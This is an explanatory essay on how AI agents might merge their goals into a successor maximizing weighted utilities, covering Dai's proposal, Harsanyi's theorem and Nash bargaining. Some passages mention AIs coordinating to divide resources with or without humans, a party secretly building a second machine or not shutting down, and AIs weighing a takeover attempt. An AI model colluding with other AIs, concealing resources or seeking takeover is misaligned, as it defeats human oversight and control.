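# Merging Utility Functions as a Bargain Between AI Agents

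## What it means for AI agents to merge their goals

Two AI agents that want different things but need the same resources can fight over those resources, divide them or trade. They could also merge by jointly building a new agent, the successor, whose goals combine theirs, and handing it everything they control. Writers on advanced AI have discussed such mergers since at least 2008, mostly as a guess about how very capable systems might settle conflicts. Nearly all the concepts and methods behind the idea come from economics, and it is hard to judge without a few terms from choice theory and bargaining theory.

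### Utility and its arbitrary scale

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent. An agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, so it ranks its options by expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. A coin flip between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agent would choose the coin flip over a guaranteed outcome worth 4, but not over a guaranteed outcome worth 6.

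The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary. Suppose an agent finds some middle outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of its best outcome and a 0.3 chance of its worst. If the best outcome is set at 1 and the worst at 0, the middle one gets 0.7. If they are set at 200 and 100 instead, the middle one gets 170, and the agent makes exactly the same choices. In general, replacing a utility function U with aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, doesn't change the agent's behavior. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they measure the same temperatures with different zero points and degree sizes.

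This is harmless for one agent but a real difficulty for two, because the agents' choices don't determine whether a gain of 0.3 on one's scale is larger than a gain of 5 on the other's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) faces this problem when it averages the utilities of many humans to get goals for a powerful AI, and acknowledges that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values." It adds them anyway, because an AI serving only one person's values would make that person a dictator. It first rescales each person's utility to the range from 0 to 1, in the spirit of one person, one vote. This is workable but only a convention, since somebody who hardly cares which outcome comes about gets the same range as somebody whose life depends on it.

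The same freedom affects the weights in a merger. A weight is the number by which the successor multiplies one party's utility before adding it to the other's. If one party restates its utility in units a tenth the size, the numbers grow tenfold, and its weight has to shrink to a tenth for the successor to make the same decisions, so a weight of 0.6 has no meaning until the parties have fixed both scales.

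### What two agents can gain by agreeing

Suppose agents A and B contest 100 units of resources. If they go to war, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and both of them know these odds. War destroys 20 units. The winner takes the remaining 80 and the loser gets nothing. Let each agent's utility be linear in resources, so that twice as many units are exactly twice as good, and count one unit as one point of utility. Then war is worth

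- 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A, and
- 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B.

A war would leave the two agents with 80 of the 100 units between them. By agreeing instead, they can gain the 20 units that the war would destroy.

The pair (48, 32) is the disagreement point, what each agent expects to get if they strike no bargain. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 48 and B more than 32 is better for both. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no change can make one party better off without making another worse off, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. Here the frontier is a straight line made up of every division that hands out all 100 units. It includes the divisions that give everything to one agent, because Pareto-optimality rules out waste but not unfairness. Both agents like a division on the frontier at least as well as war only if A gets between 48 and 68 units and B gets the rest.

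The assumption of linear utility affects how much an agent gains from a settlement. An agent with linear utility is indifferent between a 60 percent chance of 80 units and 48 units for certain, so war is worse than peace for it only because of the destruction. An agent that cares most about the first few units would value the gamble of war less, and would have more to gain from a settlement.

A and B could save their 20 units without merging, by drawing a border between them. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview with a legal scholar, applies the same reasoning to humans and misaligned AIs, arguing that even if the two sides never cooperate on anything, splitting the reachable universe is better than fighting over it, because weapons use up resources and wars destroy more. The case for merging therefore needs a further reason, either that a single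 owner would use the resources better or that two armed neighbors could not trust each other to keep to the border.

### The proposal and its history

Wei Dai, a programmer whose 1998 design for digital money the bitcoin white paper later cited, put the idea to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, on July 16, 2008. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai started from two corporations, which can cooperate by trading or by merging, and suggested that AIs would find merging much the cheaper of the two. By merging he meant that the two AIs create a third one, which tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Written out, the successor picks whatever has the highest expected value of

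$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B$$

where the two w's are the weights. It makes no difference whether one calls this an average or a sum, since dividing both weights by their total alters no decision. The form is the one that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi recommends for combining several people's preferences.

Dai concluded that if merging is that attractive, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until a single agent is left, maximizing a weighted average of its predecessors' utility functions. AIs that cannot physically merge could achieve the same result by rewriting themselves to share one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that each had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left to verify the change.

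Tim Freeman, writing on the same list, proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what program it is running. The two AIs jointly monitor the construction of a new machine that runs the program, and the first AI then shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources. Dai returned to this idea in July 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, and observed that Freeman's procedure becomes a merger if the second AI also shuts down and hands over its resources. He conjectured that the two techniques are equally powerful, meaning that AIs could achieve the same cooperation by merging as by knowing each other's programs.

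By then he had lost some confidence in the original formula. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai described two situations in which AIs that could gain from cooperating would still refuse to merge into the kind of successor he had proposed seven weeks earlier. The first arises from the shape of their goals, and the second from a difference in their priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing evidence. By 2009 he preferred to leave the successor's decision rule to cooperative game theory, which assumes binding agreements, because only such a solution gives each AI enough reason to join.

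Machine learning research later treated the idea more formally. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) examines how much a machine should prioritize each of two players who may build it to act on their behalf. The players could be individuals, companies or states. In the closely related *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), what they build could be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. The mathematics is the same whether or not the parties to a merger are AIs.

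Most readers will know the idea as a "values handshake," the name Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an openly speculative essay for April Fools' Day. In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. If they fight, either could be destroyed. Both would have to divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons, the winner might be left too weak to survive an attack by a third party, and the loser might destroy everything as it went down. Fighting also has little point if both can predict the result. So if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, both might rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in what Alexander calls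 "a 60-40 mix."

He prefers this to a treaty that gives each AI half the universe, for two reasons. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without trading. A merged agent would also present a united front to outsiders. The example of A and B lacks a gain from merging beyond the gain from peace, and the first reason supplies part of it. The "60-40 mix" is imprecise because it describes a share of output, whereas a weight multiplies a utility. A successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 will not necessarily make them 60 percent of its output.

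Dai later returned to this idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he thinks AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a greater scale, for example by merging. None of these writers had an actual merger to describe, so they relied on argument alone.

### Choosing an outcome and enforcing it

Agents that merge their goals have to solve two problems, and much of the confusion about mergers comes from conflating them. The first is bargaining over how to divide the gains. A and B both gain from any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units, but within that range, each additional unit for A is one less for B. They can settle on a single division by using a bargaining solution, which is a rule that selects an outcome given the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point.

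The other problem is enforcement. If the two agree on 60 units for A and 40 for B, nothing yet stops A from collecting its 60, waiting for B to disarm and then taking the rest. Humans guard against such betrayal with contracts and courts, but there may be no court strong enough to restrain two agents that could otherwise fight over everything in reach. Merging addresses this problem. Once both agents have handed their resources to the successor, neither can break the agreement, and the successor has no motive to, because its utility function contains the terms.

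A secure merger can hold the parties to a deal, but it doesn't help them choose one. Suppose enforcement is perfect, and A and B each submit a complete plan for the successor. If the plans match, they build the successor; if the plans differ, they go to war. If B submits a plan that gives A 55 units and B 45, A does best to submit the same plan, since war is worth only 48 to A. B also does best to match A, since it gets 45 units from the plan and only 32 from war. Neither has a reason to change its plan, so the division is stable. But a division of 50 and 50 is stable for the same reason, as is one of 67 and 33, and every other division that both parties prefer to war.

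Merging also may not solve the problem of enforcement. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an online discussion, one participant proposes that two distrustful AIs build their successor in a neutral place where both can watch closely, much as hostile governments exchange hostages in a neutral country. Another replies that this only restates the problem, because the AIs would have to trust the successor instead of each other, and either could still secretly build a second machine or fail to shut down.

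The objection is partly right. Dai had good reason to think that checking a new machine during construction is easier than checking an existing rival, because both parties can watch the construction from the start, whereas nobody observed how the rival reached its present state. But inspecting the new machine, however carefully, will not reveal what the rival has hidden elsewhere. A merger binds only the resources that the parties hand over, so it protects A only to the extent that A can tell how much B has kept back.

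### Do AIs have utility functions to merge?

Merging first requires that someone can state U_A and U_B, the utility functions in the successor's formula, and this is the assumption that draws the most doubt. A paperclip maximizer has a utility function because the thought experiment specifies one. More generally, expected utility theory shows only that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximizing some utility function. That function need not be written down anywhere inside the agent, and it may not be possible for anyone to write it down. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts their many parameters until they perform well, and no engineer enters a list of goals that a second AI could copy and multiply by a weight such as 0.4.

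Dai raised a version of this worry in his first message. He had argued earlier that intelligence is not the same as optimization, since an intelligent being may have goals, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, that he thought nobody could model as maximizing anything. He replied that an AI might satisfy such goals first, and that its work on the remaining goals would then look like optimization. This reply is rather weak, because it postpones the merger until the AIs have answered their philosophical questions, and two agents on the brink of war may not have that long.

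Other defenders of the idea say that the parties need not write out their goals. They could isolate the part of each neural network that encodes its goals and build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of the two outputs, provided that someone can find those parts. Another argument is that AIs with cleanly separable goals would tend to outcompete AIs without them, because they could merge and benefit from it. This holds only if separable AIs are nearly as capable as the rest, which nobody has established. If A's goals are tangled up with its skills and its picture of the world, A may be unable to tell B what to put into the weighted average, and B could not check the answer.

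## Why the successor would maximize a weighted sum

Even if A and B can state their utility functions, the successor could combine them in many ways, such as multiplying them or always helping whichever party is worse off. Two mathematical arguments support adding them instead. Harsanyi's argument assumes that the successor has consistent preferences of its own. A geometric argument assumes only that A and B can randomize and want to waste nothing.

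### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery, in this setting, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a group should rank lotteries if its members already have rankings of their own. Applied to a merger, his assumptions are these:

- A, B and the successor agree on the probabilities in every lottery.
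- A and B each rank lotteries by expected utility, with utility functions U_A and U_B.
- The successor also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U.
- If A and B are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the successor. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that U must have the form

$$U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B + c$$

where the two weights and c are fixed numbers. The constant c raises every option equally, so it never affects a decision.

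None of the assumptions mentions adding anything. Where the sum comes from is easiest to see in a special case, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, work through with pieces of fruit. Write (x, y) for the outcome in which A gets x units of resources and B gets y, and compare two bets on a fair coin:

- heads gives (x, y) and tails gives (0, 0);
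- heads gives (x, 0) and tails gives (0, y).

Suppose one bet gives A x units and B y units on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives A x units on heads and B y units on tails. Both bets give A an even chance of x units or nothing, so A is indifferent between them if it cares only about its own units. B is indifferent for the same reason. The successor must then be indifferent too, which means that its utility function U satisfies U(x, y) + U(0, 0) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y). If U(0, 0) is set to zero, the value of giving something to both parties is the sum of the values of giving each its part alone. Among bets that give B nothing, the successor must be indifferent whenever A is, so U(x, 0) must be a multiple of A's own utility.

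The proof for any finite number n of outcomes takes only a little linear algebra. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) treats each utility function as a vector of its values at the n outcomes. Suppose U is not a linear combination of U_A, U_B and the constant vector (1, 1, ..., 1). Then U has a nonzero component d that is perpendicular to all three, and U·d > 0. Start from the lottery that gives every outcome probability 1/n, and add a small positive multiple of d to these probabilities. They still sum to 1 because the entries of d sum to zero, and none becomes negative if the multiple is small enough. The change doesn't affect the expected utility of A or B, since d is perpendicular to U_A and U_B, but it raises the successor's expected utility, since U·d > 0. So A and B are indifferent between the two lotteries and the successor isn't, which contradicts the last assumption.

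So far the weights could be negative. A successor with U = −U_A − U_B would work against both of its makers, but it is still indifferent whenever they both are. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows which stronger conditions rule this out. If the successor likes one lottery at least as well as another whenever both parties do, neither weight is negative. Making both weights positive requires Strong Pareto, which adds that the successor strictly prefers a lottery if one party strictly prefers it and the other likes it at least as well. A and B would surely insist on this, since without it the successor could pass up a chance to benefit one of them without making the other worse off.

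The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms to determine them, whereas A and B would have to bargain over the weights. The theorem also requires A and B to assign the same probabilities to outcomes. If they disagree about how likely an outcome is, they also disagree about what a given lottery offers, and the proof fails.

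### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark denied that he had found one. Sen argued that the utilities in the theorem only represent how someone chooses between gambles, and nothing shows that they measure how well off that person is. Weymark added that the expected-utility scale is a convenience. Replacing each utility with its cube, for example, doesn't change the ranking of any two options, but the group's criterion is then no longer a plain sum of the numbers. If A's choices fit a utility equal to the square root of its resources, while its well-being rises in direct proportion to them, then a sum that includes this utility does not measure total well-being.

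Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting from a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by its total. They assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the measure of well-being must then coincide with the utilities in the theorem, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions therefore maximizes a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal. The philosopher Hilary Greaves instead argues, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, that the dispute is about words. In her view, "well-being" had no exact numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi did not contradict an established meaning when he supplied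 one.

The dispute matters less for a merger than for ethics, because A and B need only the utilities that guide their own choices under risk to decide whether to sign. The objection does apply if someone calls the merger fair because the weights are equal, since equal weights on these utilities don't show equal concern for how well A and B fare.

### The geometric argument

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the successor maximizes the expected value of something, which A and B might see no reason to accept. A geometric argument avoids this assumption. Each policy the successor could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. If A and B can randomize, for example by choosing between two policies with a coin of any bias they like, they can also reach every point on the straight line between two feasible points. The set of feasible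 points is then convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

Now take any Pareto-optimal point P. The points that are better than P for both parties fill a quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible. Two convex regions that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line, and here that line runs through P. Every line of this kind has an equation

$$w_A u_A + w_B u_B = k$$

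and the whole feasible set lies on the line or on the lower side of it, so no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than P. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then cut into the quadrant. *A fungibility theorem* (2013) states this result for any number of values and credits it to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety. Its companion, *Proof of fungibility theorem*, fills in the details.

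Weights found in this way describe an outcome without explaining how the parties reached it. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, uses the construction to work out from a finished agreement how much each party counted. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining the preferences of all humans in one AI, draws a comparison with prime numbers. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, but few calculations reach their answer by multiplying primes. Similarly, A and B might haggle or let an arbitrator decide, and a pair of weights would fit the result either way.

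If both weights are positive, any outcome that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because making one party better off without hurting the other would raise the sum. If one weight is zero, the outcome may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for both parties at once. For example, suppose B's weight is zero and A has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. The successor can then maximize the sum by giving A 50 units and destroying the rest.

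### Weights and shares of resources

In the earlier example, A and B could divide 100 units in peace. Give A the weight w and B the weight 1 − w, and let each party's utility be the square root of the units it gets. If A gets x units, the successor maximizes

$$w\sqrt{x} + (1-w)\sqrt{100-x}$$

At the best division, moving a little more to A raises the first term exactly as much as it lowers the second. This happens when the ratio of the two square roots equals the ratio of the weights, which gives

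$$x = \frac{100\,w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

A weight of 0.6 therefore gives A about 69 units. If A is to get 60 units, its weight has to be about 0.55.

Because these agents care most about their first units, any weight for A between roughly 0.39 and 0.72 leaves both better off than fighting. War gives A a 0.6 chance of 80 units, which is worth as much to it as 28.8 units for certain. B's 0.4 chance is worth as much to it as 12.8 units for certain.

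The number of units A gets for a given weight depends heavily on the shape of the utility functions. The table shows how many of the 100 units A gets when both parties have a utility function of the same form.

| Utility of x units | w = 0.5 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| √x | 50 | 60 | 69 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 50 | 88 | 98 |
| x | any division | 100 | 100 |

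Weights equal shares of resources only in the logarithmic row, so Alexander's "60-40 mix" of paperclips and thumbtacks would require logarithmic utility functions if 60 and 40 were the weights. Further down the table, small differences in weight produce very large differences in resources. If two nearly linear agents give A a weight of 0.55 instead of the intended 0.5, A gets almost nine tenths of the resources.

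Whether real AIs would resemble the upper or the lower rows is an open question, and it may depend on their developers. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs so that extra resources matter less to them the more they have, because they could then prefer a modest offer to a risky attempt at takeover. Such AIs would also be far easier to merge on moderate terms.

### Flat frontiers and lotteries

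With linear utilities, the weighted sum is wx + (1 − w)(100 − x). If w is even slightly above 0.5, each unit adds more to the sum if it goes to A, so A gets all of them. If w is exactly 0.5, every division scores 50 and the successor is indifferent. It might choose 60 and 40, but if serving B took a fraction of a percent more resources, it would give A everything. Because the Pareto frontier is a straight line, no weights make the successor prefer a point in the middle to both ends.

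The problem shrinks when the parties value resources differently. Suppose half of the 100 units are worth 2 points each to A and 1 to B, while the other half are worth 1 to A and 2 to B. With equal weights, each party gets the half it values more, for 100 points each. Splitting both halves evenly would give them 75 each. Any weight for A between one third and two thirds produces the same division, so small errors around equal weights do no harm. If A's weight rises above two thirds, however, A suddenly gets everything.

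All-or-nothing goals are harder to accommodate. In the first of Dai's two cases against his own formula, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and each scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they could both fail by fighting or by converting half each. Suppose a successor would succeed with probability 0.95 if it tried for paperclips and 0.94 if it tried for staples. With equal weights, it always tries for paperclips. The staples AI can work this out beforehand and will refuse to merge, even though its goal is barely harder to achieve. If staples get slightly more weight, the successor always tries for staples, and the paperclips AI refuses instead.

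The proposed remedy is a lottery over the weights. The two AIs toss a fair coin to decide whether to build a successor that cares only about paperclips or only about staples. Each then has about a 47 percent chance of success, well above, say, a 30 percent chance of winning a war. Linear A and B could do the same with a 0.6 chance that A's utility gets all the weight. A would expect 60 units and B would expect 40, against 48 and 32 from war. By the geometric argument, agents who can randomize can reach any point on the frontier this way. Linear agents have no reason to object to the risk. But the loser of the draw will have a strong motive to back out, so the parties should hand over their resources first and let the successor make the draw.

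One participant in the discussion of the essay on human preferences finds the remedy technically sound but unsatisfying, because the AIs choose the odds together and the lottery then produces a successor with only one party's preferences. That is true, but it is hard to see why a paperclip maximizer would object, since it wanted the best available chance of paperclips and the lottery provides it.

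Diminishing returns also keep the successor from abandoning the harder goal, without a lottery. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its product's output, and a staple takes twice as many resources to make as a paperclip. With equal weights, the successor would use about 67 of every 100 units of resources for paperclips and 33 for staples. If the utilities were linear, it would make no staples. If the staple maker wants half of the resources, it can ask for a weight of about 0.59 out of a total of 1 before agreeing to merge.

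### Fairness and the independence axiom

An agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the results' utilities and can't be higher than the highest of them. The paperclips and staples AIs, considered as a pair, seem to have this preference, since they would accept the coin toss but could not agree on either result. The economist Peter Diamond raised the underlying objection against Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to one of them. Under expected utility theory, however, the coin toss is no better than the two outcomes it might produce. Diamond concluded that a group need not satisfy the axioms that are reasonable for an individual.

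A successor that cares about fairness in each decision can leave both of its makers worse off, though. The discussion of the essay on human preferences contains a neat example. Suppose that three outcomes have these utilities for A and B:

- X is worth 0 to A and 4 to B.
- Y is worth 1 to each.
- Z is worth 4 to A and 0 to B.

Suppose the successor will face either a choice between X and Y or a choice between Y and Z, with equal probability. If it always protects the worse-off party, it chooses Y both times, and A and B each have an expected utility of 1. If it maximizes the plain sum, it chooses X in one case and Z in the other, and each has an expected utility of 2. Before they know which choice is coming, both parties would therefore rather build the successor that maximizes the sum, even though it ignores fairness.

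Diamond was writing about what a society should value, so this doesn't refute him. But A and B want fair treatment from each other only as a means to more resources, and they can secure it when they set the weights or the odds.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies idealized agents, goes further and rejects the independence axiom, the source of the difficulty. The axiom requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. In his counterexample, Alice wants to move to Atlanta and her husband Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so the couple would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. The couple agrees to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't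 come, because Bob does so well if it does. The chance of California has therefore reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston.

Garrabrant instead proposes taking the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities. For two equally weighted parties, this means multiplying their expected utilities and taking the square root. With the following illustrative numbers, this rule reproduces the couple's behavior.

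| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Without California, Boston has the higher product, at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 against Atlanta's 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With California, the plan that falls back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.44 and Bob 0.84, for a product of about 0.37, while the plan that falls back on Boston gives them 0.40 and 0.90, for a product of 0.36. A weighted sum can't produce this switch. Atlanta gives Alice 0.2 more than Boston and Bob 0.3 less whether or not California was ever possible, so fixed weights favor the same city in both situations. Geometric averaging also picks a single point on the flat frontier. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 and linear utilities, the product is largest when A gets exactly 60 units. However, the result depends on where each party puts its zero point, which doesn't affect which option maximizes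 a weighted sum.

The standard defense of independence is that agents who violate it can be exploited. Once the offer has fallen through, somebody could charge the couple a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would decline, because they are following a plan that made sense before they knew about the job. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that dropping the axiom makes an agent neither irrational nor exploitable. A better objection is that the couple could move to Boston and both be happier if Bob compensated Alice with something she valued enough. Garrabrant stipulates that Bob has nothing like that to give, which is plausible for a couple choosing a city but less so for two AIs dividing resources.

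Even a successor that used the geometric mean would start with a policy on the Pareto frontier, which would also maximize some weighted sum of A's and B's utilities. It would behave differently from a successor using that weighted sum only when choices arose that A and B had not planned for. If A and B can foresee the range of choices well enough, they can account for it when they set the weights, and B has no reason to ask for more. Otherwise, a successor with fixed weights might give A one windfall after another without ever compensating B.

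## How bargaining sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum but is compatible with any pair of positive weights. A and B care which weights are chosen, because anything A gains from a higher weight is a loss for B. Economists have developed two kinds of rule for choosing them. A bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point, here the war, and divides what the parties gain by avoiding it. A rescaling rule puts both utilities on a common scale and then weights them equally.

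### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He looked for a rule that picks one outcome from everything they could achieve together, and he required four things of it:

- The outcome stays the same if a party restates its utility with a different zero and unit.
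- No feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- If the situation is symmetric, both parties gain equally.
- If the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains,

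$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

where d_A and d_B are the disagreement payoffs. If A and B have linear utilities and A gets x units, the product is (x − 48)(68 − x), which is largest at x = 58. A gets 58 units and B gets 42, so each has 10 more than it could expect from war. A division of 60 and 40 would instead split the 20 saved units in proportion to the odds of winning, with 12 for A and 8 for B.

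A product looks nothing like a weighted sum, but maximizing it implies one. Let u* be the Nash outcome and v any other feasible outcome. Since A and B can randomize, they could move a tiny step from u* toward v, and that step cannot raise the product. For tiny steps, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors. Therefore

$$\frac{v_A - u^*_A}{u^*_A - d_A} + \frac{v_B - u^*_B}{u^*_B - d_B} \le 0$$

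and no feasible outcome has a higher weighted sum than u* when the weights are

$$w_A = \frac{1}{u^*_A - d_A}, \qquad w_B = \frac{1}{u^*_B - d_B}$$

The party with the smaller gain gets the larger weight. This is mostly a conversion of units rather than a subsidy, since the same gain is a smaller number on a coarser scale.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects, and each values a collection at the sum of what he thinks each object is worth. The product of their gains is largest when Bill ends up 12 points better off and Jack 5, so Bill's utility gets a weight of 1/12 and Jack's gets 1/5.

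| Object | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
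| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

A successor with these weights would give each object to whoever has the higher weighted value for it, which results in the same trade as the Nash solution. If it added the raw values instead, Bill would keep the ball, but only because of the arbitrary scales on which the two utilities are written.

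The weights don't help find the solution, though, because calculating them requires the gains, which are known only once the bargain is solved. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on combining utility functions, therefore classifies the Nash solution as a "collective" normalization, in which the scale for one utility depends on the others.

If A and B have linear utilities, each gains 10, so their weights are equal and the successor is indifferent between all divisions. A and B would have to write the division of 58 and 42 into the successor's instructions, or hold a lottery that gives A's utility all the weight with probability 0.58.

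Square-root utilities avoid this problem. War is then worth 0.6 × √80, or about 5.37, to A and about 3.58 to B. The product of gains is largest when A gets about 59 units, so A gains 2.33 and B gains 2.81. The weights are the reciprocals of these gains, scaled to add up to 1. A's weight is about 0.55, and a successor with that weight chooses the same division without further instructions.

### Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains

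Nash's fourth condition has drawn the most criticism. Suppose war is worth 0 to both A and B, and they can randomize among three plans with payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The Nash solution is the third plan. Then a fourth plan becomes available, worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. For any given payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before, yet the Nash solution moves to the new plan and B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

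Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the fourth condition with a monotonicity condition that rules out such cases, and again found that only one solution remains. Let m_A be the most A could get without pushing B below its disagreement payoff, and define m_B in the same way. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

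$$\frac{u_A - d_A}{m_A - d_A} = \frac{u_B - d_B}{m_B - d_B}$$

With the fourth plan available, each party gets about 0.77, so both benefit from it.

In the war example, the two solutions hardly differ. With linear utilities, each party could gain at most 20 units, so each gains half of that and the split is again 58 and 42. With square-root utilities, A could get at most 87.2 units and B at most 71.2. Each gets about 58 percent of its largest possible gain in utility, so A receives 59.0 units, compared with 59.2 under the Nash solution.

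The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ when there is a cap on how much one party can get. Suppose utilities are linear and war is still worth 48 to A and 32 to B, but no settlement can give A more than 60 units. The Nash solution still gives A 58 units, because that division is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A only 55.5, because A's largest possible gain drops to 12 while B's is still 20. It is debatable whether A should lose 2.5 units because settlements above 60, which it would not have received anyway, are ruled out.

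Both solutions give a party less if it dislikes risk. If A's utility is linear and only B's is a square root, B gets about 30.5 units under Nash and 30.8 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, instead of 42. B accepts because it values its chance in a war at only 12.8 certain units. This is a problem for the proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse. Such an AI would be easier to settle with, but it would get less whenever it bargained with a less risk-averse one, and its developer may not want to accept that loss.

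The egalitarian solution is simpler. It raises both parties' gains by equal amounts until they reach the frontier. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) places it in a wider family of solutions. Adding options never leaves either party worse off under this rule, as it can under the other two. But the rule requires a common scale for the parties' utilities. If both utilities are linear and count one point per unit, A gets 58 units. If B's utility instead counts two points per unit, B needs fewer units for the same gain, and A gets 61.3.

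In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) sees a divide throughout bargaining theory between solutions that treat utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond one party's choices, such as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the egalitarian solution, which needs utilities to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. A and B could measure their gains in resources. With square-root utilities, A values war the same as receiving 28.8 units for certain, and B the same as receiving 12.8, so equal gains in resources give A 58 units, while equal gains in utility give it 62.5. Neither measure is obviously right, and A and B will prefer different ones.

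### Equal weights after rescaling

The oldest rescaling rule sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, then adds the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the axioms the economist Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no satisfactory voting rule exists. Peitler and Schlag derive it more simply. If one outcome is best for A and worst for B, and another is the reverse, a judge who ignores the parties' identities has to be indifferent between them, so A's full range of utility must count as much as B's. Peitler and Schlag's remaining axioms extend this result to larger sets of outcomes.

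They offer two versions because they can relax Arrow's conditions in two ways, and the versions differ in which outcomes count toward the range. One counts everything that could conceivably happen, and the other counts only what is currently feasible. For bargaining, they recommend the second and leave out any outcome that a party would reject in favor of disagreement. In the square-root case, if the range covers all divisions of the 100 units, the weights are equal and A gets 50. If it covers only the divisions that both prefer to war, A's range is narrower than B's, so A's weight rises to 0.55 and A gets 60.

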